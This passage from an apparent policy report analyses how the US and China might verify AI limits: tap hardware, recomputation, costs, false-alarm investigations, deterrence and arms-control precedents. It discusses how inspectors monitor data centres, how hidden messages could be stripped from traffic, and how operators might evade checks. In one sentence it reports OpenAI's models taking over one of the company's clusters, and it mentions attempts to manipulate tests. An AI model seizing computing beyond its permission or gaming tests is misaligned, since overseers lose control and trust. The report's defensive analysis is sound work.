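These are not minor finishing touches, because DiFR's accuracy is worth little if someone can tamper with the server that runs it.

### Other builders

*Fides* is an example of what programmers can build without a data centre. It is a prototype of a network tap that hashes packets and checks whether a cluster is doing only inference. Its developers wrote it to fit *AI 2040: Plan A*, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, for how the United States and China could slow the race to superintelligence. They say that 11 of Amodo's 17 strands have some path that needs only software. The other six would need special hardware or people on site.

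MIRI contributes designs and experiments, including Cankaya's simulated gateway and the program that reproduces the rounding of Nvidia chips. Cankaya points to the company Tampersec and the SL5 task force for work on protecting the hardware.

The community working on this software is small. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes a two-day workshop in Berkeley that the Future of Life Institute initiated and about 40 people attended. Attendees mostly agreed on a first version, which would add monitoring devices to existing data centres and use a small sealed cluster to check what the devices record. They disagreed about whether a finished system would change political leaders' decisions. The field was short of engineers and money.

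More money appears to be going to tools for private customers. Attestable, which combines zero-knowledge proofs with trusted execution environments, raised $30 million in August 2026, according to *Attestable获3000万美元种子轮融资* (2026), a brief that the Chinese site DoNews labels as machine-generated. The company reportedly tested its proofs on a model with 30 billion parameters and sells mainly to customers in finance, healthcare and critical infrastructure. Halcyon Futures has invested in both Attestable and Lucid. Anthropic's FlashProve, the free prototype for proving which model produced an answer, also has obvious commercial uses.

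China has at least one commercial tool for a related job, Kimi's Vendor Verifier, which checks whether outside hosts run Moonshot's Kimi models properly. It works because the weights are public and anyone can run a local copy for comparison, so it would not help with a closed model.

The Berkeley participants found safety research emerging in mainland China but described a community working on treaty verification there as "essentially nonexistent". That may be somewhat out of date, because Chinese and Western researchers have since written about verification together, though building the equipment would take much more work than writing papers. In Cankaya's design, each country relies only on computers that it has built or vetted itself, so an American tap or auditing computer can't stand in for a Chinese one. The system will lack its Chinese side unless a Chinese team builds its own versions.

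| Builder | Available now | In development or testing | Main customers or purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lucid | Receipts, rented computers, engineering services | European testbed; recomputation planned | Companies with compliance duties; AI agreements |
| Amodo | Contract engineering | Taps with DiFR, bandwidth limits, memory wipes | AI agreements, alongside other engineering clients |
| *Fides* | Open-source test code | A software tap for inference-only clusters | AI agreements |
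| MIRI | Designs, simulations, rounding software | Bandwidth experiments | AI agreements |
| Attestable | Proofs of inference, as reported | Not stated | Finance, healthcare, infrastructure |
| Anthropic | FlashProve, a research prototype | Faster and broader proofs | AI users; possibly rules on pacing |
| Moonshot | Vendor Verifier | Not stated | Users of Kimi models |

Several of these products could become parts of a treaty system, but none is a complete system. A buyer who wanted to inspect the Guizhou data centre tomorrow could get code, components and engineers, but would have to build the rest of the system.

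### From 16 chips to 100,000

Lucid Computing's testbed has two servers. A data centre with 100,000 chips, at eight per server, has 12,500. Lucid adds a security board and a network card to each server, so a data centre of that size would need at least 25,000 added devices. Lucid calls scaling up an unsolved problem and considers the hardest parts to be the number of devices and making sure each is correctly installed.

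Some invented but plausible numbers show why. If a team takes half an hour to fit and test each device, ten teams working eight hours a day would need about five months. If 2% of the devices fail each year, the site would have about ten failures a week, and someone would have to decide whether each one was an ordinary fault or sabotage. In a pilot with four such devices, the same rate would produce about one failure every twelve years, so a successful pilot would provide very little evidence about repairs.

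Inspectors could check the installation by opening a random sample of servers. As with recomputation, 300 clean checks would still be consistent with a 1% violation rate, which here means 125 servers, or 1,000 chips. To reduce that to around 100 chips, they would have to open about 3,000 servers, almost a quarter of those in the building.

Monitoring the boundary requires far fewer devices. If inspectors divided the site into groups of 250 chips and tapped each group's link to the outside, they would have 400 boundaries to watch. If they tapped only the cables that leave the building, they might have a handful. But they would need to be much more confident that there is no other route out, including radio signals and power lines. Cankaya notes that the best filters for power lines are low-volume products assembled and tested largely by hand, so somebody would have to design a version for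 mass production.

The chips also vary. Lucid plans to validate its power estimates on H100s, and Cankaya's rounding software covers four types of Nvidia chip. A site in Guizhou might use several generations of Nvidia and Huawei hardware, each with its own power profile, firmware and arithmetic. Each additional type of chip would need new measurements and possibly new devices.

Connections inside a rack are especially hard to tap because many of them are copper. A splitter can divide the light in a fibre, but a tap on a copper cable has to read the electrical signal and send it on, which adds delay. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* considers changing the switch that connects the chips or adding a component to the cable. Both options need the manufacturer's help and at least a year of preparation before production. Taps placed only between racks would miss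 any traffic that stays inside one. A modern rack can hold dozens of chips, and 33 H100s would be enough to break the strictest proposed limit on further training within 90 days.

Several other components exist only in part. Researchers have used a programmable switch to build an active warden, the device that removes hidden messages from network traffic. Cankaya thinks a treaty would need one built from fixed circuits, which are harder to tamper with, and writes that nobody has made that version. Cankaya considers building it the task that is most ready for engineers to start.

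Security testing also gets harder with scale. A government could buy the same monitoring devices, build a replica of the inspection system, and practise attacking it in secret for as long as it liked. An attack that worked on one server would probably work on every server with the same board. Lucid's red team can find such flaws in one version, but each new board, chip and software update would need another round of testing.

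### What it would cost

Cankaya wants the added equipment to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. These limits are a judgement about what companies and governments would accept. In an earlier study of network taps, Cankaya set a stricter limit of 5%, with the same ideal of less than 1%.

The published cost figures are mostly estimates. Cankaya estimates the initial cost of taps at the edge of the building at under 0.01% of the cost of the data centre, and of optical taps inside it, which would record only random samples of the traffic, at roughly 0.2% to 1.5%. For a data centre with 100,000 chips, assuming a round $4 billion, that is under $400,000 for the taps at the edge and roughly $8 million to $60 million for the optical taps.

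| Item | Share of the data centre's cost | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Taps at the edge | Under 0.01% | Under $400,000 |
| Taps inside the building | 0.2% to 1.5% | $8 million to $60 million |
| Cankaya's ideal limit | 1% | $40 million |
| Cankaya's upper limit | 10% | $400 million |

Taps at the edge seem to cost almost nothing, but they are only one part of the system. Hard drives for a year's traffic could cost up to €22.5 million, according to the estimate for Cankaya's gateway. That is more than half of the ideal budget. The operator would also pay for shielding, guards, inspections, an auditing room and lost computing time. The total would fit within the 10% limit but probably not the 1% limit.

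For a design like Lucid's, the budget per server is more informative. One per cent of $4 billion is $3,200 for each of 12,500 servers. That has to cover a security board, a programmable network card, installation and maintenance. At 10%, the budget would be a generous $32,000 per server.

Slower computing also adds to the cost. Verde's fixed-order software made inference take at least 58% longer, which is well over the limit if a company uses it for everything. In a vendor's talk, *Verifiable Compute & Building Trust in Agentic Supply Chains*, the speaker put the computing cost of the product at 10% of the cost of the work it documents, which would equal Cankaya's upper limit. That figure comes from the vendor's demonstration with a medical-imaging model, and the product, which keeps a verifiable record of how someone built and tested a model, does not have to withstand a hostile state.

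A pilot could provide better numbers even if its security failed. Lucid and Amodo will learn how long the devices take to install, how often they fail and how much they slow the servers. Those measurements would be worth publishing alongside the results of the attacks.

### Published timelines

The available timelines describe different stages, and some are conditions or goals more than forecasts.

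| Stage | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration of Cankaya's gateway | A few months | Estimate for a small engineering team |
| Lucid's pilot, including attacks and repairs | 18 months | Project plan |
| Taps for copper cables, before manufacturing begins | At least a year | Estimate, with help from chip or component makers |
| Installing a finished system | Weeks or months | Cankaya's design requirement |
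| Verifying rules on AI in data centres | Within a few years | Oxford study, if governments make a serious effort |

The last row comes from *Verification for International AI Governance*, which deliberately makes pessimistic assumptions about the technology and the politics. It concludes that inspectors could verify some agreements with existing hardware, but that others would need major investment in new equipment. Lucid has fifteen people and the field is small enough to meet in one room in Berkeley, so the condition about serious effort does not yet appear to be met.

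The stages also happen partly in sequence. If Lucid finishes in early 2028 and the design holds up, engineers would still have to turn it into something factories can produce, test that version, and fit it to thousands of servers. Even if this went well, a large installation before 2029 would be surprising. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect their research to be fully automated by 2028. On that timeline, the tools would not be ready when they are needed.

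A government could shorten the wait by paying several teams to work in parallel and ordering parts before the tests end. It could also begin with a less demanding agreement that uses taps at the edge of a few declared data centres and recomputation of open-weight models. This would avoid the need to tap copper cables and most of the secrecy problems. Cankaya's study of taps also recommends starting with a demonstration limited to inference.

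### Who pays for the work

Companies already buy ways to show where their data and chips are. European firms may have to keep personal data in certain countries, and the EU's AI Act requires evidence about some AI systems. American export controls also create demand, because foreign buyers of advanced chips may have to convince the US government that the chips will not end up in China.

*Verifying The Stack* (2026) comes from Alvarez & Marsal, a consultancy that earns money from this kind of work. The firm discloses that it is the US Commerce Department-approved security consultant for part of a supercomputer at KAUST, a university in Saudi Arabia. While at another firm, its team also helped design the controlled environment behind a compliance framework for G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates. The paper's stated goal is to reconcile fast deployment with "adversary denial".

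Customers in this market pay for work that could be reused to verify a treaty. Lucid needs secure server identities, location checks and tamper-evident receipts to serve them, and the European testbed uses similar components. Having these customers also gives a small company a reason to keep its engineers in years when no government is ordering inspection equipment.

But the two kinds of buyer need protection from different people. A bank that rents computers wants to know only that its own work ran in Frankfurt on the model it ordered, whatever else the data centre was doing. An inspector in Guizhou has to account for every chip to know that none of them did forbidden work.

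The bank and its supplier also both want the check to succeed. The supplier chooses suitable hardware, keeps the system running and loses business if it fails. Under a treaty, the operator might be trying to cheat, with help from a government's intelligence service. Nexithon Technologies observes that Lucid's strongest guarantees apply when one operator controls the whole path, which suits a company that rents out its own machines, but in Guizhou that operator would be the party under inspection.

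Commercial customers are usually content to trust Intel or Nvidia, and a company of fifteen people will probably spend most of its time on the features its customers ask for. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says it is cautiously optimistic about AI verification and that industry has laid an important foundation for it. But it would be surprised if commercial products became as secure as states demand in arms control. Commercial customers could therefore pay for much of the early engineering and still leave the most difficult part to governments or philanthropists.

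The builders also have an incentive to sound confident, because Amodo Design wants engineering contracts and Lucid sells verification, and both gain if policymakers believe the problem is solvable. Their descriptions of progress can be optimistic. For example, Amodo writes that Lucid is already operating its testbed, but in its own announcement Lucid talks about getting the project started and asks for suggestions about what to test.

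Both companies have nevertheless publicly acknowledged shortcomings. Amodo's SitRep marks most of the work as late or not begun, and Lucid says it can't detect undeclared computers. These admissions are more credible than promises, although a company seeking grants also benefits from listing gaps that money could fill. Neither company has much reason to announce that a gap can't be closed.

Lucid's arrangement with its host institute is the best safeguard, because the people attacking the system are separate from those selling it. The safeguard is limited because Lucid still chose the three claims and published the acceptance targets. A system could meet all four targets and still fail against an attack the institute lacked the time or equipment to try, so the published results will need to list all the attacks attempted, including those that failed.

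## Would Washington and Beijing accept the checks and act on the results?

When the auditing computers in Guizhou recompute a recorded answer, they will sometimes get a different one. The company may have run a forbidden model, but a memory chip may also have failed, or a software update may have changed how the computers round numbers. False alarms are certain if inspectors make enough checks, so the two governments need to agree beforehand on how to determine the cause of a mismatch.

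If an honest data centre produces one false mismatch in every 100,000 checks, inspectors who make a million checks a year will get about ten false alarms. The number will vary by chance, reaching 16 or more in about one year in 20. At the 8,200 checks a day needed to catch a one-in-a-million violation, the average rises to about 30 false alarms a year.

Most alarms will be false even if some operators cheat. Suppose one of 20 data centres cheats in a way that adds ten genuine mismatches a year. With a million checks at each site, inspectors will see about 200 false alarms and ten genuine ones. If they treated every alarm as proof of cheating, they would be wrong about 95% of the time.

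### From a mismatch to an accusation

A staged investigation would let inspectors rule out innocent explanations cheaply before anyone makes an accusation. It might go like this (the deadlines are invented):

| Step | Deadline | What it can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the check on all the auditing computers | 1 day | Whether the inspectors' own equipment failed |
| Find where the two answers diverge | 2 days | Whether the error looks like a momentary fault or a different model |
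| Compare the company's logs with its chips and software | 1 week | Whether someone recorded a setting wrongly, or a known bug is to blame |
| Check 300 more records from the same machines and dates | 2 weeks | Whether the problem is isolated |
| Visit the site, examine the machines and interview staff | 30 days | Whether someone replaced a model or rewired equipment |

The second step works because a momentary fault usually changes only one token in the answer, and everything after that token should still be what the approved model would have written next. A different model would usually produce many tokens that the approved model would not have written. The fourth step has a 95% chance of finding another violation if 1% of the work on those machines breaks the rule.

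A cheat would try to make an investigation last as long as the agreement allowed. A thousand diverted chips could reach the strictest proposed limit on training in about a month, so a 30-day investigation might end just as the forbidden run did. The agreement would therefore need interim measures, such as restricting the suspect servers to approved inference until the investigation ends and requiring the company to preserve their contents. An honest company would face these measures perhaps ten times a year and lose some business each time, which is tolerable if they cover a few servers but not if they cover the whole building.

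Even proof of a violation doesn't show who caused it. It could have been a ministry, a company, one employee or a hacker. It could also have been an AI system acting without instructions, as when OpenAI's models took over one of the company's clusters in July. A treaty could make each government answerable for every declared data centre in its territory, whoever was at fault. That would settle who must fix the problem, but the other government would still want to know whether the violation was deliberate before choosing a penalty.

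Other incidents would leave no time for a staged inquiry. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports that experts in an unofficial dialogue between the two countries warned that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, leaders might have minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked. Logs and hashes could help reconstruct such an event later, but a telephone line would be more useful in the first hour. The notification system that the two governments discussed in September would serve roughly that purpose. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that experts saw room for agreed communication protocols despite the rivalry and American accusations of AI theft.

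### Who would decide

IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* suggests a standing body for incidents that could also handle disputed mismatches. A coordinating group would oversee subgroups of technical officials, industry representatives and cybersecurity specialists, and its tasks would include consultation and review after an incident. The body is modeled on the 1998 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers discuss encounters at sea and in the air.

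That model is vulnerable to disputes over other issues. Beijing cancelled the maritime meetings in August 2022 to protest US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, and they did not resume until 2024. A verification agreement would need its inquiries to continue during such disputes, because that is when each side will be most inclined to treat a mismatch as evidence of cheating.

A joint commission can also deadlock. The United States and the Soviet Union had one for their 1972 treaty on missile defences. American satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in 1983 that appeared to violate the treaty, but Moscow did not admit the violation until 1989. A panel with members from other countries could at least publish a finding, although neither power is likely to let outsiders order it to shut down a data centre. In practice, each government would decide for itself whether the other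 had cheated. The investigation would give its leaders, and perhaps its allies, evidence they would believe.

Governments may also prefer not to find a violation. A president with a trade deal at stake has a reason to accept a weak excuse, while one who wants to leave the agreement has a reason to reject even a good explanation. Fixed deadlines with automatic consequences would reduce both risks. For instance, if a mismatch were still unexplained after 30 days, the other side could suspend its own waiting period until it received an answer.

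### When a penalty deters

Under the rule Cankaya applies to sampling, the chance of detection must exceed 10% for a penalty of 100 to deter a cheat who would gain 10.

False alarms raise that figure. Suppose each one has a 1% chance of ending in a wrongful penalty. With ten false alarms a year, an honest operator has a

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 10%

chance of being punished anyway. Only the additional risk from cheating deters, so the chance of detection now has to exceed about 20%. Harsh penalties and careless investigations therefore work badly together.

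The penalty also has to be credible. Early detection matters too, because a side caught after finishing a powerful model keeps the model. If inspectors find the project in time to stop it, the cheating side loses the gain and is also penalized. The table leaves out wrongful penalties.

| Gain | Penalty | Chance that the other side imposes it | Detection needed if the cheat keeps the gain | Detection needed if discovery cancels the gain |
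|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 100% | 10% | 9% |
| 10 | 100 | 25% | 40% | 29% |
| 200 | 100 | 100% | Impossible | 67% |
| 200 | 100 | 25% | Impossible | 89% |

The lower two rows describe a government that expects cheating to bring a decisive military lead. If it would keep that lead after being caught, no chance of detection is high enough to deter it. If the cheating would be discovered early, deterrence is possible but requires a 67% chance of detection, and the chance of finding a hidden site is only 51% if the six approaches to verification really amount to two. Deterrence is much more plausible for a company that wants a few months' commercial advantage, and in declared buildings, where early detection is realistic.

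IFP compares sampling with tax audits, where the possibility of an audit keeps most people honest. The comparison is fair for detection but weaker for enforcement, because Washington or Beijing would have to punish another nuclear power rather than fine a cheat through the courts.

The most believable penalty for cheating is for the honest side to stop observing the limits too, since it would want to do that anyway. This works well if the cheating has only just begun, but it is a weak penalty if the cheater is already far ahead.

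Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes avoiding that position by having both sides slow down early. She formerly chaired the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, the international body that sets standards against money laundering. She accepts that perfect verification is impossible and wants cheating to be detectable and have serious enough consequences that compliance is the better strategy. The two governments would agree on warning signs, such as AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests, or unusual growth in computing. If the signs indicated that a dangerous ability was approaching faster than the safeguards, both sides would slow or pause specified work.

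Braking early lowers the gain from a short period of cheating, so it addresses the worst cases in the table well. But some warning signs are harder to observe than others. Inspectors could measure growth in computing from meters and chip counts. They would learn about attempts to manipulate tests mainly from the company that ran the tests, and a government that expected to win the race would have little reason to report those attempts.

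### Lessons from the Soviet inspections

On 24 November 2026, five days after the Shenzhen meeting, the Safe AI Forum published the paper by Shih and colleagues on how the two countries might verify commitments on AI. Its twelve authors, who include Wang Dong and Zhang Xueyu of Peking University, use lessons from past cooperation to work out what is and isn't possible. They describe *oversight-based*, *proof-based* and *infrastructure-based* verification, three approaches that could complement one another. Of the methods in this report, audits and interviews fit naturally under the first approach, zero-knowledge proofs under the second, and network taps under the third.

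Shih and colleagues also discuss how the two countries could do research on these tools that both would trust. They present the mechanisms as possibilities that vary in maturity and still need testing and talks with public authorities and industry. The paper shows that specialists from both countries can agree on a vocabulary and a research agenda, but it doesn't show whether either government would agree to an inspection.

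The best precedent for joint research is probably the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) cites it as an example of technical cooperation between rivals. The experiment grew out of a dispute over how to measure the size of Soviet nuclear tests. The Reagan administration had reported that some tests had probably exceeded the 150-kiloton limit. American analysts estimated the size of the explosions from seismic waves, and many seismologists thought the estimates were too high because they did not fully account for a difference in geology. The rock in Nevada absorbs more of the waves' energy than the rock at the main Soviet test site.

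In August 1988, Soviet scientists brought instruments to Nevada and measured an American nuclear test. The following month, American scientists did the same at Semipalatinsk, in what is now Kazakhstan. Each side could compare its methods on an explosion it had observed at close range. The two governments agreed on new verification rules in 1990, and the treaty they had signed in 1974 came into force that December.

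The same procedure would suit AI. American and Chinese engineers could attach their own taps to a small cluster in each country and run jobs whose contents both sides knew, including some deliberate violations. Together they would measure how often the system missed violations and how often it flagged permitted jobs as violations. Neither side would need to reveal a valuable model, because the jobs could use open-weight ones.

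Missile inspections are another useful comparison. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles. For 13 years, American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk, and Soviet (later Russian) inspectors lived beside a plant in Utah. They checked what left each site, much as a gateway would check the data leaving Guizhou, but could not move freely inside. The two countries also worked together on satellite monitoring, inspection techniques and exchanges of missile data, according to Tech Policy Press, which acknowledges that the analogy with AI is incomplete.

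The comparison fails in several places. An inspector can see and count large objects like missiles, but the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that a person in the same room as a computer can learn essentially nothing about its calculations without special tools. Missiles also belonged to the state and sat idle, whereas private companies own most AI chips and use them constantly for customers with their own secrets.

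Nuclear arms control also moved more slowly. The nuclear testing treaty took effect sixteen years after it was signed. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of breaking the missile treaty, and in 2019 it left the treaty with the dispute unresolved. IFP estimates that the American lead in AI is only about eight months.

Finally, the Soviet Union and the United States had roughly equal nuclear forces, so a limit at the same level was fair to both. In AI, the United States has seven to eight times as much computing power as China. The Soviet example may also have a drawback for a Chinese audience. An American commentary in Townhall (2026) recounts that when the comparison was made, a Chinese counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

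### Whether to bargain with chips

If both sides stopped where they are now, the United States would stay ahead. Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They want Washington to be ready to threaten to hold back Chinese AI ("throttling"), and to drop the threat in exchange for a mutual agreement to slow down.

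Controls on advanced chips are the obvious way for the United States to punish China for cheating. But Washington already restricts these chips, and it tightened the rules in the week of the Shenzhen meeting. If Beijing believes the controls will continue whatever it does, the threat of controls gives it no reason to comply. The United States would have to offer to relax some of them after successful inspections, or keep some further restriction in reserve.

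Several American analysts oppose loosening export controls in return for Chinese safety commitments. A Carnegie Endowment commentary (2026) says Washington should reject such "chips for safety" deals, as it did in 2024. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want to keep export controls, open-source policy and access to American models out of the talks. They prefer a modest exchange of technical practices to an arms-control agreement. Excluding model access would rule out most of the checks described here, since testing a closed American model requires access to it.

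Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, makes the fullest case for doing without a treaty for now. He argues that binding agreements with real force are probably impossible at present, so each country should make its own AI safer out of self-interest, an approach he calls "AI safety in parallel". The two sides would share selected information about threats and how to test for dangerous abilities. If a technique made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable, he would probably want even an adversary to adopt it.

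Sheehan thinks talks can build each side's confidence that the other understands the risks, without requiring trust in its intentions. Chinese officials who say they test for a danger could be lying, but their answers to detailed questions will often show whether they have thought seriously about it. This approach makes sense for risks that threaten the country creating them, such as losing control of a model. It helps much less when one side gains by taking a risk that the other would share. A government could know that its rival understands automated AI research and still not know whether the rival has paused it. Sheehan accepts that his approach may not be enough and treats binding agreements as a possible bonus.

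The disagreement depends partly on whether restraint is in each country's interest. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) adds that governments can constrain the development and use of advanced models in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. If restraint is in both countries' interest, better software could make a deal possible, but it won't change the minds of leaders who believe they would win a race and survive it.

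### Building the tools before the agreement

IFP avoids choosing between these positions. It wants the United States to develop verification tools now, because they would take years to build and would still be useful if no treaty followed. For example, companies could use them to prove to one another that they had left dangerous virus research out of their training data. IFP warns that without such tools, governments that wanted to limit a few dangerous activities might have to pause AI development or shut down data centres instead.

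Project Vela is a good precedent for starting early. The Pentagon's research agency began the programme in 1959 to detect nuclear explosions. The first Vela satellites went into orbit in October 1963, a week after the treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space took effect. IFP wants the agency's successor, DARPA, to run a similar programme for AI.

By some optimistic estimates, barely 50 people in the world work on technical verification of AI. IFP proposes that government, industry and charitable donors form a consortium, led jointly by CAISI and industry, to pay for the work and obtain hardware. A rack of the newest equipment can cost over $3 million, and a good cluster for prototypes might cost tens of millions. The consortium would eventually build a data centre that others could fully verify.

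Its most useful proposal is a contest in which several teams would each receive a small cluster drawing less than a megawatt, sign mock agreements about how to use it, and then try to cheat. Teams would win prizes for breaking an agreement without getting caught or for proving that someone else had broken one. Governments would learn about false accusations as well as missed violations if the organisers also penalised teams for accusing an honest rival.

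A contest among friendly teams would still be milder than real inspections, since no country's national security would depend on the result. IFP also wants tighter controls on chipmaking equipment, so that American firms make virtually all AI chips. But Cankaya's auditing environment needs each side to bring computers it has reason to trust, which would be harder for China without advanced chips of its own. The auditing room needs only a few racks, so Washington could probably make an exception if it wanted to.

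### Opinion in Beijing and Washington

Xi has endorsed the general aim. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes him calling in July for measures against losing control of AI, including "technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems". That phrase could cover treaty inspections or a purely domestic system. MIRI wants an agreement and chose the quotation as a promising sign.

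Chinese-language writing often supports cooperation in similarly broad terms. Wang and Zhang, the two Peking University scholars who later worked on the Safe AI Forum paper, favour consultation over technological confrontation and common security over one country's monopoly in *全球人工智能治理的中国愿景* ("China's vision for global AI governance", 2025). An editor's note in the Chinese edition of the article by Xiao, of Tsinghua University, says that dialogue cannot remove strategic competition but can manage shared risks and build "技术信心" (technical confidence). Xiao also notes that the heads of Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng and Z.ai's co-founder Tang Jie, have begun to discuss the risks more openly.

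Xiao's colleague Dong comes closer to endorsing actual tools. Dong writes that cryptography can already prove to an outside party that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data, and that developers need not be the only ones who hold the records. Dong thus accepts the principle behind much of the software, though this is not yet an argument for letting an American team into Guizhou.

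Others suspect American motives. Chinese state media have accused the United States of conflating AI safety with a geopolitical blockade, according to Kimmel, a former American diplomat. Catherine Thorbecke argues in a September column, carried by Jewish World Review, that Chinese officials take the dangers seriously but need persuading that "AI safety" isn't another name for holding China back. According to an article in China-US Focus, each side first asks whether a proposal for cooperation would give the other an advantage. Inspections would fail that test in Beijing if they came with new chip controls, and in Washington if they gave Chinese engineers access to closed American models.

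American officials have been blunter. The Center for American Progress reports that Bessent rejected a pause on 8 September "because the Chinese won't pause". Taken literally, this supports verification, because it implies that a pause might be acceptable if China demonstrably joined it. But Bessent also wants American laboratories to keep their lead, and no inspection can reconcile that with a limit that lets China catch up. The think tank itself disagrees with him, arguing that AI safety needs time most of all and that the two governments could help to create it.

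Before the September summit, Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, thought a sweeping agreement to slow AI was unlikely but agreement on the most dangerous risks was possible. Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety*, expected little agreement at all. The summit produced a communication channel but no limits, which was close to both forecasts.

The American public may be more willing than its government to accept checks. In an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, quoted in josefely (2026), *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, 64% of adults said that AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. But the poll did not cover Chinese inspections in the United States, and many people who want slower AI might still object to them. A formal treaty would also need a two-thirds vote in the Senate. A president could make a less formal agreement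 alone, but the next president could abandon it just as easily, and Beijing would take that into account.

### Military sites

Both governments would almost certainly want to keep military computers out of the inspections. Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* points out that many dangerous uses of advanced AI, such as finding unknown software flaws or persuading people to become spies, are also valuable to armed forces and intelligence agencies. A military exemption would therefore cover some of the abilities that an agreement is most likely to limit.

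An exemption could also be very large. If China exempted 5% of the 1.8 million H100-equivalents estimated to be on its territory, 90,000 would go unchecked. That is enough for nearly three 90-day training runs of 10²⁶ operations at once. The same share of America's 14 million would be 700,000, enough for more than 20 such runs.

A narrower exemption could limit the number of chips but keep their work secret. Inspectors would check only the size of each exempt site and the speed of its outside connections. A site with 1,000 chips would need about 290 days for a training run of 10²⁵ operations. The agreement would also have to cap the total number of exempt chips, because many small sites could share a training run. These caps would limit secret training but not the secret use of trained models, since about 16 chips can run a very large model.

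Neither side appears ready to give up military AI. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* includes a Chinese expert view that a total ban on AI in nuclear command would be unrealistic. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) suggests a more modest step, an official dialogue on military uses that would build on the 2024 understanding about nuclear weapons. Rules on human control could develop separately in that dialogue. Inspectors would struggle to check them because the evidence would be in military command systems that no government will open to a rival.

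### Getting inspectors and equipment through the door

Inspections of declared civilian sites would involve what *Verification for International AI Governance* describes as a trade-off between transparency and security, because inspectors who can see more can also steal more. A host could reduce this risk by covering unrelated equipment, escorting visitors and allowing only instruments that both sides had examined, as hosts do in chemical weapons inspections. The inspectors would need the right to choose the room and the time, because the company could otherwise prepare the machines beforehand.

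Domestic law could also hinder inspections. The American law that put the chemical weapons treaty into effect required inspectors to have a company's consent or a warrant. China's Data Security Law forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without official approval. Both governments would probably need new legislation to make inspections routine.

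US export controls would also cause a problem, because the American computers in a Guizhou auditing room would contain fast AI chips that Washington keeps from China. Under American rules, taking a controlled chip into China counts as an export even if the owner plans to bring it back. These computers could not be brought back, because they would have read the Chinese company's weights. Washington would therefore have to license a few racks of restricted chips to stay in China under joint guard until they were destroyed. Sharing a design file for a tap, or having a technical conversation with Chinese engineers, might need a licence too.

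Chinese computers in Virginia would face the opposite barrier, since the United States has spent years removing Huawei equipment from its networks. Each government would be admitting hardware that its own security agencies regard as a possible spying device. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) describes Chinese fears of tampering and back doors. A standing list of approved inspection equipment, with licences that neither side could revoke during an investigation, would keep a trade dispute from stopping the checks.

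### Monitoring tools and domestic surveillance

A system that records all the traffic leaving a data centre would also interest a domestic security service. The company has to keep a complete, orderly archive of its users' conversations for months so that inspectors can choose samples later. The inspectors see only hashes, but the company's own government could demand the conversations themselves. A program that screens conversations for help with biological weapons could also screen them for criticism of a leader.

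Sheehan describes how China first built its system of model registration and testing to control information online, and later used it for labels on AI-generated content, companion chatbots and AI agents. That change was from censorship towards safety, but a system used for safety could also be turned to censorship. Misuse is a risk in the United States too, and IFP makes it a condition of its American proposals that they not create a regulatory apparatus that someone is likely to misuse.

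Engineers can reduce the temptation. Keeping records for 90 days instead of a year would cut the largest storage estimate from 1,260 petabytes to about 310, although inspectors would have less time to return to an old case. The company could also encrypt the archive and split the key with the foreign inspectors. Its own government would then need a rival's help to read the archive, so users would have some protection because the two countries distrust each other.

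That protection would cover only the treaty archive. It would not stop a company from keeping a second, readable copy, or a government from ordering the company to keep one. Rules that need only chip counts or training totals would avoid this problem almost entirely. It would be worst under limits on use, which require someone to examine conversations.
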